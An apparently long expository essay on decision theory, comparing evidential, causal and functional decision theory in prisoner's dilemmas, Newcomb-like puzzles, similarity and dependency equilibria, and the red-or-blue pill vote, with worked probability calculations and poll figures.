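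Data about other people quickly weaken the evidence that Alice's choice gives her about Sue's. Suppose Alice begins by thinking every rate of cooperation equally likely, then reads the results of Hofstadter's trial and treats his friends as people like her and Sue. After counting the six cooperators and fourteen defectors, she would estimate Sue's chance of cooperating at 8/23 if she cooperates herself and 7/23 if she defects. The difference is about 0.04, which is still more than enough for Neal's stakes but far below one half. If she knew the exact rate, and knew that each person chose independently at that rate, her own choice would give her no evidence about Sue's.

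Oesterheld illustrates the same loss with a story about a postal worker. A participant in a Hofstadter game goes to post her "C", and the clerk, who forecasts these games almost perfectly, tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. Given that forecast, her own choice provides almost no further evidence about what the others will do, so EDT recommends defecting. The clerk has told every participant something similar, and most defect for this reason. Oesterheld argues that they would do better with an updateless policy of ignoring such forecasts, since a player who has not yet heard one would want people who reason like her to cooperate whatever the clerk tells them.

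### What a player already knows about herself

Alice may also know why she is inclined to choose as she does. If she and Sue tend to choose alike because both crave quick money, the tickle defence applies to Alice as it did to the cat lover. Once she has noticed the craving, *c* equals *d*, so EDT recommends the same choice as CDT.

Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, accepts this reasoning about cravings but points out that the players might instead share a way of deliberating whose outcome depends partly on chance. Alice could then know her initial beliefs and desires, and her leanings at every later stage, without knowing what she will decide. She can learn that only by deciding, and until then she must treat each possible decision as evidence of what Sue decides.

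Hofstadter's correspondents lend Ahmed some support. Nagel wanted to cooperate but defected, as did the mathematics writer Martin Gardner, who called the dilemma horrible and made his choice with a sigh of regret. Neither man's feelings would have reliably predicted his answer. But Ahmed's reply preserves only the evidence that remains after Alice has taken her leanings into account. If she leans towards defection for an hour and changes her mind at the last minute, the cause may be some distraction that Sue does not share. The remaining correlation could easily exceed 0.001 and still be far below one half, so the reply supports cooperation much more strongly at Neal's stakes than at the standard ones.

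A player's reasons also limit which other players her choice is evidence about. Oesterheld observes that if she cooperates only because she accepts the argument for superrationality, she learns nothing about how nineteen people who dismiss that argument will choose. A player called Dennis also can't exploit the correlation by adopting the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". He would adopt it because it serves him, and the same reason would lead a player called Dana to adopt a rule that excuses Dana.

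This restriction also matters for cases like the toxoplasmosis example. In Oesterheld's version, a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses, which the gum helps to prevent. The people in the study presumably chewed because they felt like it. Someone who has read the study and refrains because of an evidential calculation has a reason that none of them had, so her restraint is little evidence about her genes. The same problem applies to Alice. Few embezzlers use a Beta distribution to decide, and her choice is a fair sample from the population of embezzlers only if the others decide in something like the way she does.

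### Partners from one population or from several

Neal accepts that EDT can tell Alice to cooperate but thinks she should defect anyway. He imagines pairing embezzlers at random from a single population. Cooperators and defectors are then equally likely to meet a cooperator, so cooperators leave the country with $1,000 less on average than defectors. Anyone who asks the defectors why they aren't rich is mistaken, because they are richer than the cooperators. Hofstadter's trial had the same pattern, except that each defector faced six cooperators and each cooperator faced only five.

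Cooperators can average more than defectors if the embezzlers come from separate groups and each meets a partner from her own group. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and that 90% of one and 10% of the other cooperate. Nine tenths of all cooperators belong to the first group, so the chance that a cooperator has a cooperating partner is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and cooperators average $820,000. Defectors have a 0.18 chance of a cooperating partner and average $181,000. Within each group, however, defectors still average $1,000 more than cooperators. Neal concludes that Alice should defect here as well, because she has no control over which group she belongs to. He attributes any discomfort with this conclusion to moral feelings that conflict with the assumption that she cares nothing for Sue.

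An evidential theorist can agree with Neal about the single population if Alice knows its cooperation rate, since EDT then tells her to defect. Her reason to cooperate comes from not knowing the rate. The Beta calculation in effect treats her as belonging to one of many possible groups. If the rates of real groups followed a Beta(*a*, *a*) distribution, cooperators would meet cooperators with the probability she uses, (*a* + 1)/(2*a* + 1). Neal's comparison within one population holds the rate fixed when she is unsure of it, so it does not show that she has miscalculated. It does show that her reason is fragile, because Alice and Sue would both switch to defecting if someone told them their group's rate, even though the payoffs and their partners would be the same.

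For a functional theorist, it matters why the groups differ. If members of the first group cooperate because their parents raised them to trust people, their choices do not depend on the output of Alice's decision procedure, and she should defect. But she should cooperate if they do so because they run her procedure. Let *s* be the probability that Sue runs the same procedure as Alice, and suppose her choice is otherwise independent of Alice's. FDT recommends cooperating if *s* is above one half with the standard payoffs, or above 0.001 with Neal's. EDT sets the same thresholds for *c* − *d*, but a shared upbringing can raise *c* − *d* without raising *s*.

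Neal has another reason for resisting the comparison with Newcomb's problem, which is that the predictor there examines each chooser individually, while Sue's choice is as good a guide to any other embezzler of her type as it is to Alice. He therefore likens the prisoner's dilemma to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the opaque box holds the million if most people in the population take one box. This makes it harder to believe that Alice controls what Sue does, but it does not change the evidential calculation.

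### Equilibrium among similar players

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, propose a version of the Nash equilibrium for players who may change their strategies together. It applies to symmetric games, in which everyone has the same options and payoffs. Suppose everyone is playing strategy *s*, which may be a random mixture of acts, and one player considers switching to *s*′. She assumes that each of the others would switch with her with probability *b* and would otherwise keep playing *s*. The players are in a *b*-similarity equilibrium if no switch would benefit her on this assumption. For two players, this means that for every alternative *s*′,

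*u*(*s*, *s*) ≥ *u*(*s*′, *b* *s*′ + (1 − *b*) *s*),

where *u*(*x*, *y*) is the payoff from playing *x* against *y*.

When *b* = 0, nobody switches with her and the condition is the ordinary one for a Nash equilibrium. When *b* = 1, everyone switches with her and the condition becomes *u*(*s*, *s*) ≥ *u*(*s*′, *s*′), so *s* must be the best strategy for all of them to share. In the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, a player who abandons mutual defection expects *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × (−1) = 2*b* − 1 instead of 0, which is better if *b* is above one half. A player who abandons mutual cooperation expects (1 − *b*) × 2 instead of 1, which is better if *b* is below one half. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium when *b* is below one half, and mutual cooperation is the only one when *b* is above it.

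The similarity *b* differs from the probability of a match. If the other player copies her with probability one half and otherwise tosses a coin, they match with probability 0.75, the threshold found earlier for EDT.

Similarity can also select among several Nash equilibria. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 5 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both Nash equilibria. A player who switches from hare to stag expects 5*b* instead of 3, so only the joint stag hunt remains an equilibrium when *b* is above 3/5.

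For intermediate values of *b*, some games have no such equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues give an example like rock, paper, scissors, but with payoffs of 1 each for choosing the same act, 2 for winning and −2 for losing. If both players choose the same act, either would gain by switching to the act that beats it, unless the other is certain to switch too. If they mix their acts, either would gain by settling on a single act, provided the other might settle on it too. Two-player symmetric games with only two acts always have such an equilibrium, whatever the value of *b*.

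Kundu and colleagues designed the concept to describe how language models choose when told how similar they are to the other player. They do not claim that a rational player must reason this way, and they note that a causal theorist who sees the similarity as only a correlation will defect whatever the value of *b*.

They liken the *b* = 1 end of the scale to the Kantian equilibrium of the economist John Roemer, in which each player asks which strategy she would want everyone to follow. Someone can ask this for moral reasons without expecting the others to do the same, whereas a player with *b* = 1 does expect it. The best shared strategy may be a random one. In Hofstadter's "Platonia dilemma", each of twenty people may send a telegram claiming a billion dollars, but the sponsor pays only if exactly one arrives. Their best shared strategy is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send a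 telegram only if one particular number comes up, which gives each a chance of just under 2% of winning. A player who doesn't roll that number will be tempted to send a telegram anyway. Hofstadter answers that someone who gives in never really decided to abide by the die.

In *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), Spohn makes the correlation between the players' acts part of the solution instead of fixing it in advance. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over both players' acts in which every act with positive probability has the highest expected payoff available to the player, calculated with the probabilities of the other's acts given that act. (For acts with probability zero, Spohn takes the limit of distributions in which every combination of acts has positive probability.) In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation qualifies if each player believes that, in the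 unlikely event that she defected, the other would almost certainly have defected too. In one of the mixed equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each have probability 3/8, and the two mismatches each have probability 1/8. The probability that one player cooperates is then 3/4 given that the other cooperates and 1/4 given that the other defects. The difference is one half, which is exactly the difference at which an evidential player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

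Every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so mutual defection is one too. Spohn's concept therefore allows cooperation without requiring it, though no other dependency equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma gives either player more than mutual cooperation does. Spohn criticises a simpler argument, close to Hofstadter's, that players in the same situation must act alike and so should cooperate. He agrees with the conclusion but finds the argument too quick, since players who both defect also act alike.

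Spohn admits that dependency equilibria look like causal nonsense, because each player's act seems to depend on the other's. He replies that a correlation may point to a common cause. A player's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her act, and some earlier factor may have shaped both players' states of mind, so neither has to believe that the acts influence each other. This removes the causal loop, but a causal theorist will hold the earlier factor fixed, like the rest of the past, so the dominance argument for defecting still applies.

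### Cooperation with distant agents

Oesterheld thinks that superrationality seldom matters between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. He applies it instead to a universe large enough to contain vast numbers of civilisations that can never interact. Some of their inhabitants may reason as we do but want different things. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering, but lives where little remains, might be able to do far more for art than against suffering, while an art lover elsewhere could do more against suffering than for art. If each helps the other's cause when doing so requires little sacrifice, both gain, although neither will ever see the other's help. The correlation with any one stranger can be very weak and still matter, because there may be so many strangers. If an agent's cooperation raises the probability that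 each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point, she can expect ten million more cooperators. Treutlein (2023) models this idea formally in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, using a generalised form of dependency equilibrium. In the model, an agent's gains depend on what she believes about the others' values, and if she is certain that they all share hers, there is nothing to trade. The cooperators must also settle on the same compromise between their values without communicating, and Treutlein leaves open how they should choose it and what each would do if there were no compromise. CDT gives a selfless agent no more reason to join such a scheme than it gives Alice to cooperate with Sue.

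## When two reasoners count as running the same procedure

Under FDT, Alice should cooperate if Sue is likely enough to be running the same procedure. This advice assumes there is a fact about which procedure each of them runs. An engineer who has copied a program can check that both machines run the same code, but Alice and Sue have no code to compare. Even for a machine, it can be unclear which function it computes.

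### MacAskill's two calculators

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign land that is identical except that it displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336. For 3 − 5, the ordinary one displays −2 and the foreign one displays 2.

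If the foreigners use the minus sign as we do, their calculator works out the answer and reports its negative, which is a different function. But if a minus sign in their country marks a positive number and its absence marks a negative one, both calculators compute the same function and differ only in notation. MacAskill sees no deeper fact that could decide between these descriptions, so whether the two physical processes run the same algorithm depends on how people interpret the displays. He concludes that FDT gives no definite advice even when a predictor simulates the chooser, because the simulation runs her algorithm under some interpretations but not others.

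A commenter on MacAskill's essay replies that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a fixed rule translates the workings of one into those of the other. A simulation that answers "deux boîtes" has made the same prediction as one that answers "two boxes". The simulation may weigh more and run faster than the chooser, but she can ignore these differences because they don't affect the payoffs.

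Suppose two machines play a prisoner's dilemma by lighting a lamp, and the second is wired in reverse, so that it shows red when the first shows green and green when the first shows red. If green counts as cooperation for the first machine and red counts as cooperation for the second, they always make the same move. If green counts as cooperation for both, they always make opposite moves. Anyone who knows the wiring and the rules can infer one move from the other, whether they call the programs identical or opposite. FDT relies on this dependence between the moves and doesn't require deciding whether the programs are the same.

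MacAskill expects this kind of reply and thinks the problem returns, because translations are too easy to find. On most accounts of physical computation, one process can run many algorithms at once under different mappings. If some part of the US economy happened to be isomorphic to a chooser's algorithm, supposing a different output would mean supposing a different economy, and she would have to consider the economy when choosing between boxes. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of the essay, agrees that a successful account must avoid this result.

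One way to avoid counting unrelated processes as the same procedure is to allow only simple translations between them. If one calculator shows the negative of what another shows, "reverse the sign" is a short rule that someone can state before either displays anything. A rule that matched the economy to a person's deliberation would probably have to list the correspondences one by one, and then nobody could use it to predict anything. But simplicity comes in degrees, and FDT does not specify how simple a translation must be.

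Demski also argues that we need facts about computation for other purposes. Someone who thinks an animal suffers because of what its nervous system computes already believes there are such facts. The argument will not persuade people who reject that view of the mind. Demski separately suggests that these dependencies might be partly subjective, like the probabilities a person has before seeing any evidence. Alice and an observer could then reasonably disagree about whether Sue's choice depends on Alice's procedure. Demski admits that the extra indeterminacy is a drawback.

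### Supposing that a procedure gives a different answer

Even when two machines clearly run the same program, FDT has to evaluate answers that the program will not give, which is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is something other than 7336. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition a counterpossible.

An agent can overrate a bad act if she is careless about how she supposes that she takes it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If she asks what is probable given that she takes the $1, she may reason that, being sensible, she would presumably have a good reason to take it, such as a stranger nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. If she gives this explanation a probability of 0.2, the expected value of taking the $1 is 0.2 × $1,000 + 0.8 × $1 = $200.80, which is more than $100. But if there is no such buyer, taking the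 $1 would leave her $99 poorer than taking the $100.

The logician's "if" is no safer, because it makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false. A program choosing between $1 and $100 might accept the sentence "if I take the $100, I get nothing" and therefore take the $1. Because it doesn't take the $100, the sentence is true in the logician's sense, so the program gives up $99 without accepting anything false. Programs that choose by proving theorems about their own acts must be designed to avoid this error.

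Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* questions whether mathematical practice offers a better reading of "if". Mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime in order to derive a contradiction, and accept whatever follows. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then on the supposition that it recommends two, the opaque box is empty, contains a million dollars and contains a round square.

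*Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists several less drastic ways to imagine that a false sum is true. The numeral "1048" might refer to some other number, or everything to the right of the equals sign might be in base 16. Similarly, we could imagine that FDT makes an exception for this one problem, that it models alternatives differently in every problem, or that "FDT" is the name of another theory. These suppositions have different consequences, and the instruction to imagine a different output does not specify which one to use.

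Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. A chooser also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change. The comparison suits a chooser who has not yet worked out her answer, but one who already knows it is more like a mathematician asking what would follow if a proved theorem were false.

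Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most agents can avoid supposing anything impossible. "My decision procedure" can refer to whichever procedure a person has, just as "the tallest building in town" would refer to a different building if the town had grown differently. Because the person might have had another procedure, "my procedure outputs two boxes" may be false without being impossible. The supposition is impossible only if they are certain which function they run and hold this fixed while supposing a different output. Few people have that certainty, though an artificial agent with access to its source code might.

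Kocurek's reading still favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor would have examined whatever procedure the chooser had. Copies are a harder case, because the result depends on why one copy's program would have been different. If the engineer had written a different program, both copies would have run it, but a copying error in one would have left the other unaffected. A functional theorist wants the copy to imagine the engineer's change and not the error, so she needs a further reason for choosing that supposition.

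Schwarz also asks whether, when we suppose that FDT gives a different output in one problem, we may keep its outputs in other problems fixed. A commenter on Schwarz's review gives the example of three identical autopilots that issue commands many times a second and control an aircraft by majority vote. Suppose that their sensors differ slightly and that one autopilot is considering whether to bank left. If it supposes a different output only for its exact readings, the other two autopilots, which have different readings, issue the same commands as before and outvote it. If it supposes a different output for all similar readings, all three bank left together. But its readings a moment ago were similar too, so the aircraft should already be banking, and the instruments show that it isn't. The commenter thinks that FDT would crash the aircraft. Schwarz agrees that the supposition would extend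 to past outputs but does not see why a crash would follow.

### Two players who match 80% of the time

The same question arises when players are similar but not identical, because one player's supposition about her own output may or may not change what she should expect of the other. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, considers two players in a prisoner's dilemma whose decision functions are similar and whose choices are "80% correlated". When one player supposes that her procedure outputs "cooperate", Topper sets the probability that the other cooperates at 0.8. With the payoffs used for the copies, cooperating scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 and defecting scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. (Topper's own payoffs rescale these and give 5.8 and 5.2.) Cooperating scores higher, as it does under EDT whenever the chance of a match is above 0.75.

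FDT permits this calculation if the whole correlation comes from the procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares say that imperfect copying or prediction weakens the dependence without eliminating it, just as one calculator's display is still good evidence of another's even though a cosmic ray might corrupt either. But an 80% match rate can arise in other ways. In the table, the "shift" is Sue's chance of cooperating if Alice cooperates, minus Sue's chance of cooperating if Alice defects. Alice cannot tell by introspection how the shared gene influences her.

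| Why Alice and Sue match 80% of the time | Shift under EDT | Shift under FDT | EDT's advice | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sue runs Alice's procedure, but an error reverses her answer 20% of the time | 0.6 | 0.6 | cooperate | cooperate |
| Sue runs Alice's procedure 30% of the time, a shared gene makes them match 30% of the time, and otherwise Sue tosses a coin | 0.6 | 0.3 | cooperate | defect |
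| A shared gene makes them match 60% of the time, and otherwise Sue tosses a coin | 0.6 | 0 | cooperate | defect |

FDT and EDT both recommend cooperating only if the shift is above one half. FDT therefore agrees with EDT only if more than five sixths of the correlation comes from the shared procedure. At Neal's stakes, where the threshold is 0.001, that share only has to exceed 1/600.

Topper stipulates that the players' decision functions are similar, so the calculation is consistent with FDT on that assumption. Without it, an FDT theorist who takes the shift from the match rate alone is using the number EDT would use.

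*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) argues that relying on statistical correlation turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT. The essay considers a repair that counts only correlations with the outputs of other algorithms and ignores those with genes or lesions. Its counterexample is an algorithm that checks a person for a lung lesion and, if it finds one, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her choice is now correlated with an algorithm's output, so under the repaired theory she should not smoke, although abstaining would not change what the algorithm found.

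Defenders and critics of functional decision theory (FDT) can agree on the physical facts and still disagree about what depends on a decision. MacAskill imagines a lesion that makes people tend to take one box. An agent looks for the lesion and fills the opaque box if the lesion will make the chooser a one-boxer. The blogger omnizoid, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, says that the agent's report depends on the chooser's decision because it concerns what the chooser's brain will produce. Heighn, who defends FDT, replies that the agent examines only the lesion, so the report is merely correlated with the decision. FDT recommends taking both boxes on Heighn's view and only one on omnizoid's.

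MacAskill adds that we could make the lesion more like a predictor in tiny steps, and at some step FDT's advice would suddenly change. Several commenters answer that any rule for picking the best option can do this. For example, a traveller comparing two equally good hotels switches when one becomes a cent cheaper. This answers MacAskill if dependence grows gradually, so that one small step takes it past a threshold, but not if dependence is either present or absent.

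Demski sketches how dependence could come in degrees. MacAskill had described a predictor who bases forecasts on nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Suppose a Scottish chooser leans towards two boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If she supposes that she takes one box, she might suppose that those 10% do too. This could change the record of Scottish choices a little, though perhaps not enough to change the forecast. The dependence extends only to people who share the relevant part of her reasoning. To apply the idea to Alice and Sue, we would need to know which parts of Alice's reasoning produce her answer and whether Sue shares them.

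### Schwarz's Procreation case

Schwarz gives an example of what can go wrong when a chooser supposes that everyone who follows FDT would choose differently. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

Suppose that a happy, childless life is worth 100 to the man, a miserable life with children 20, and never existing 0. Let *r* be the probability that his father's choice came from the same procedure facing the same problem, and suppose that if it didn't, his father would still have had him. If the procedure outputs "have children", the man exists and gets 20. If it outputs "stay childless", he exists only with probability 1 − *r*, so the expected value is 100 × (1 − *r*). FDT therefore recommends having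 children if *r* is above 0.8. CDT and EDT recommend staying childless, because they take his existence as given, and 100 is more than 20.

Schwarz thinks FDT's advice is plainly wrong, because the son already exists and nothing he does can change that. FDT also can't be defended in the usual way, by arguing that people do better if they have the disposition it recommends, because the son's disposition had no effect on his father. An engineer who could design only the son would therefore make him follow CDT.

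Some defenders reply that the story is impossible. One commenter points out that if every generation certainly follows the same reasoning, the father's own father must have made the same choice, and so on back through the family. But an ancestor whose existence was not at stake would have stayed childless, ending the family line. Schwarz answers that he never meant the match between father and son to be certain. Another commenter argues that the father's existence did not depend on the choice in the way the son's does, so the father faced a different problem and their choices are not linked. Schwarz replies that the son merely has reason to believe the problems were the same.

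The second defence is risky for a functional theorist. If a difference of this kind means that a father and his son run different procedures, differences between Alice's and Sue's circumstances may mean that they do too. The theorist needs a standard that treats the father's problem as relevantly different but still counts ordinary people who reason alike as running the same procedure.

Heighn has a different objection, that the case punishes the man for following FDT and not for what he decides. His father follows FDT, so the man's existence is at stake only if he follows it too. omnizoid replies that the man could follow CDT and be happy. Heighn answers that the man is choosing whether to have children, not which theory to follow.

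Which theory does better depends on what we assume about the fathers. If every father follows FDT and has children, sons who follow CDT get 100 and sons who follow FDT get 20. If fathers follow the same theory as their sons and face the same problem, fathers who follow CDT stay childless, so their sons never exist and get 0, while sons who follow FDT get 20. Schwarz specifies the father's theory, so in his story the follower of FDT does worse. A functional theorist has to say that he still chooses rationally, just as she says of someone who sees a full box and leaves the extra $1,000.

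Schwarz grants that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he would rather build an agent that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. Such an agent can cooperate with its twin without knowing whether the two run the same procedure, though this approach doesn't help selfish players.

### What a measure of partial sameness would require

A functional theorist needs a numerical measure of how much Sue's chance of cooperating would change if Alice's procedure gave a different answer. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* says that this measure must not depend on irrelevant resemblances, such as whether two people make similar jokes, or on how often their final decisions match. The essay expresses doubt that any such measure exists. The measure would also have to give the same result when someone relabels a machine's outputs, and allow for small differences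 in what the players observe. For Alice to use it, she must be able to estimate it from evidence she could have.

Schwarz objected that a chooser who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic cannot consistently assign probabilities while supposing something they rule out. Kocurek has since proposed treating the supposition as a temporary change in what the chooser's terms mean. A theorist can describe her beliefs from outside in ordinary logic, so the probabilities still obey the usual rules. This makes impossible suppositions coherent, but Kocurek leaves open which reinterpretations are reasonable in a given context. That choice would also settle how far a change in Alice's procedure extends to Sue's. Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial which assumptions about dependence yield the most utility.

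Demski points to logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has worked out whether they are true. It lets a program be uncertain about its own output even though that output follows from its code. So far, however, researchers have used it to define only a conditional that is closer in spirit to EDT and matches FDT's advice in some problems but not in general.

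MacAskill calls FDT a "promissory note" until someone explains when two reasoners count as running the same procedure. Demski answers that CDT also takes the structure of a problem as given, and that logical dependence might be easier to learn than causal independence. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself could easily infer that it controls the simulation, and might find it harder to discover that the two run on separate computers. But if its partner matched it only 80% of the time, a record of their moves could look the same whether the cause was a shared procedure or something like a shared gene.

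## The red and blue pill vote when each voter chooses independently

In the pill vote, each voter privately chooses a red pill or a blue pill. If more than half choose blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, those who chose blue die and those who chose red live. The two unanimous results are equally good because nobody dies in either, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma, players do worse if they all defect than if they all cooperate.

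Suppose that a voter's choice gives her no evidence about how anyone else will choose, and that nobody else runs her decision procedure. She then assigns the same probabilities to the other votes whichever pill she considers, so CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT all recommend the same choice. Their recommendation depends on how much she values other people's lives and how she expects them to vote.

### What people say they would choose

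Know Your Meme's *Red Button or Blue Button Question* traces the puzzle to an April 2023 Reddit poll about two buttons. That August, the Twitter user lisatomic5 posted the pill version, which came from a 12-year-old. The writer Tim Urban revived the button version on X (formerly Twitter) on 24 April 2026, and the YouTuber MrBeast soon spread it. Soave (2026) called the correct answer obvious in *You Should Press the Red Button, Never the Blue Button*, but most people who answered the polls disagreed with him.

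| Poll | Date | Responses | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, buttons | 20 April 2023 | about 3,700 | 70% | 30% |
| lisatomic5, pills | 13 August 2023 | 68,774 | 64.9% | 35.1% |
| Tim Urban, buttons | 24 April 2026 | over 95,500 | 57.9% | 42.1% |
| YouGov, buttons | 1–5 May 2026 | 562 | 64% | 19% |

The Reddit figures omit about 300 people who only wanted to see the results. In YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026), a survey of US adults, the remaining 17% were unsure.

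The pill poll put only its respondents at risk, whereas Urban asked his readers to imagine everyone in the world voting. He also didn't say what happens if exactly half press blue, which counts as a loss for blue in the pill version.

These results are weak evidence of how people would vote if lives depended on it. Answering blue in a poll carries no risk and makes a person look generous. The social media polls also counted only people who felt like responding. YouGov addressed that problem by weighting its sample to resemble the adult population, but its respondents were in no danger either. Blue would have lost Urban's poll if one in seven of the people who answered blue had switched to red out of fear, and slightly less than one in four would have been enough in the pill poll. Some commentators expect nearly everyone to choose red in a real vote, while others expect people to band together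 as they often do in disasters. A voter who has seen the polls should still be very unsure what share of the others will choose blue.

### A voter who cares only about surviving

One reply to Urban, viewed more than 600,000 times, insisted that nobody has any logical reason to press blue. This is correct for a purely selfish voter. *Pressing the Button* (Kreuder, 2026) sets out this voter's options in a grid. If more than half of the voters press blue, she lives whichever button she presses. If fewer than half do, she lives only if she presses red.

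The grid omits the case in which the others split evenly and her vote decides the result. She survives either way, because pressing blue gives blue a majority and pressing red keeps her safe. Red therefore weakly dominates blue for her.

Everyone choosing red is a Nash equilibrium, since anyone who switched to blue alone would die. Everyone choosing blue is also an equilibrium, because a voter would live whether or not she switched to red. Among selfish voters, even a blue majority of one is an equilibrium, because a blue voter who switched would gain nothing for herself, though the other blue voters would die. A losing blue minority is not an equilibrium, because each of its members would have done better by choosing red.

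A small chance of mistakes gives selfish voters a reason to choose red. Suppose three of them all intend to choose blue, but each takes the wrong pill 1% of the time. A voter who takes blue dies if both of the others take red by mistake, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Each voter can avoid this risk by choosing red. Only the all-red equilibrium is what game theorists call "trembling-hand perfect", meaning that players would still keep to it when everyone makes errors with some very small probability.

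However, a tiny concern for the others is enough to make the blue equilibrium stable too. Suppose that all three voters intend to choose blue, and one of them values each of the other lives at *v* times her own. Exactly one of the others slips with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, and her blue vote then saves the one who didn't. Both slip with probability 0.0001, and her blue vote then kills her. She therefore sticks with blue if 0.0198 × *v* is greater than 0.0001, so *v* must be above about 0.005. If all three intend to choose red instead, she would switch to blue only if *v* were above 49.5, because both of the others take red with probability 0.9801 and she would then die without saving anyone. A voter whose *v* is between these two thresholds does best to choose whatever the others intend to choose.

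### How much a voter must value other lives

Suppose that a larger vote has 101 voters, so that our voter has 100 others to think about. If more than 50 of them choose blue, everyone lives whatever she does. If exactly 50 do, her vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the collective result given how everyone else votes, and choosing blue saves 50 people. If fewer than 50 do, she dies if she chooses blue, and saves nobody. So if she chooses blue, she would save 50 lives at one possible count of the others' blue votes, and she would die at 50 possible counts. If she thinks all the counts are equally likely, she should choose blue if *v* is greater than 1.

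More generally, with *n* other voters, where *n* is even, she should choose blue if

*v* × (*n*/2) × P(exactly *n*/2 others choose blue) > P(fewer than *n*/2 others choose blue).

The left side is the value of the lives she can expect to save, and the right side is her chance of dying.

For a large electorate, we can describe her expectations by a curve *f* over the possible blue shares from 0 to 1, where a higher curve means that shares near that point are more probable. The possible shares are 1/*n* apart, so the probability of an exact tie is about *f*(1/2)/*n*. Multiplying this by the *n*/2 lives at stake cancels *n*, and the rule becomes

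*v* × *f*(1/2)/2 > P(red wins).

A larger electorate makes a pivotal vote rarer, but the vote saves proportionately more people when it happens.

Suppose her belief follows the Beta(1/2, 1/2) curve, from the same family that Neal used for Alice's beliefs about embezzlers. This curve is U-shaped, so she thinks a lopsided vote is more likely than a close one. It is also symmetric, so red wins with probability 0.5. Its height at one half is 2/π, or about 0.637. She should therefore choose blue only if *v* is greater than 2 × 0.5/0.637, or about 1.57, which means she must value a stranger's life at over one and a half times her own.

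Other beliefs give very different answers. The bell curves in the table have a standard deviation of 0.05, so about two thirds of the probability lies within five percentage points of the expected share.

| Belief about the blue share | Chance that red wins | *f*(1/2) | Choose blue if *v* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.57 |
| Any share from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
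| Any share from 0.25 to 0.75 equally likely | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Any share from 0.33 to 0.83 equally likely | 0.34 | 2 | 0.34 |
| Bell curve around 0.6 | 0.02 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| Bell curve around 0.4 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.8 |
| Bell curve around 0.3 | nearly 1 | 0.003 | about 750 |

Someone who values every life equally has *v* = 1. She should choose blue if she thinks each count of blue votes is more likely than the one before it, up to an even split. A tie is then more likely than any of the *n*/2 counts that would kill her, so *n*/2 times the probability of a tie is greater than her chance of dying. But if she is fairly confident that blue will fall well short of half, she should choose red. Two people who care equally about strangers can therefore choose different pills if they expect different votes.

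The calculation depends on her being unsure what share of voters will choose blue. If she knew that each of eight billion people would independently choose blue with a probability of exactly 0.49, the chance of a tie would be too small to matter, and voting blue would almost certainly kill her without saving anyone. If the probability were exactly 0.5, she could expect to save about 36,000 lives by choosing blue, at a 50% risk of dying. Nobody could know the rate that precisely, so she has to average over the rates she considers possible, which gives a less extreme result.

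### One expected life for half of one's own

Suppose that eight billion people vote and our voter thinks any blue share from 0.25 to 0.75 is equally likely. If she chooses red, she can expect about 1.5 billion others to die. If she chooses blue, she can expect one fewer death among them, but she has a 50% chance of dying herself. She can't prevent the rest of the 1.5 billion deaths, so they should not affect her choice. She is comparing one expected death among the others with half an expected death of her own, and if she values all lives equally, she should choose blue. Some advocates of red disagree because they consider the reduction far too small to justify the risk.

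Kreuder calls it nearly a statistical impossibility that a single press would decide the result, but adds that billions of lives might make up for the tiny probability. In this example the chance is about one in four billion, with four billion lives at stake. The pivotal-vote rule assumes that a voter doesn't treat a probability that small as zero. A voter who does will choose red however much she values other people.

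It also assumes that the value of saving people is proportional to their number. Some blue voters say they want to save everyone, which suggests that they give extra weight to a result with no deaths. This makes little difference, because the extra value is also multiplied by the chance of a tie. To double the case for blue in a vote of eight billion, the extra value would have to be worth another four billion lives.

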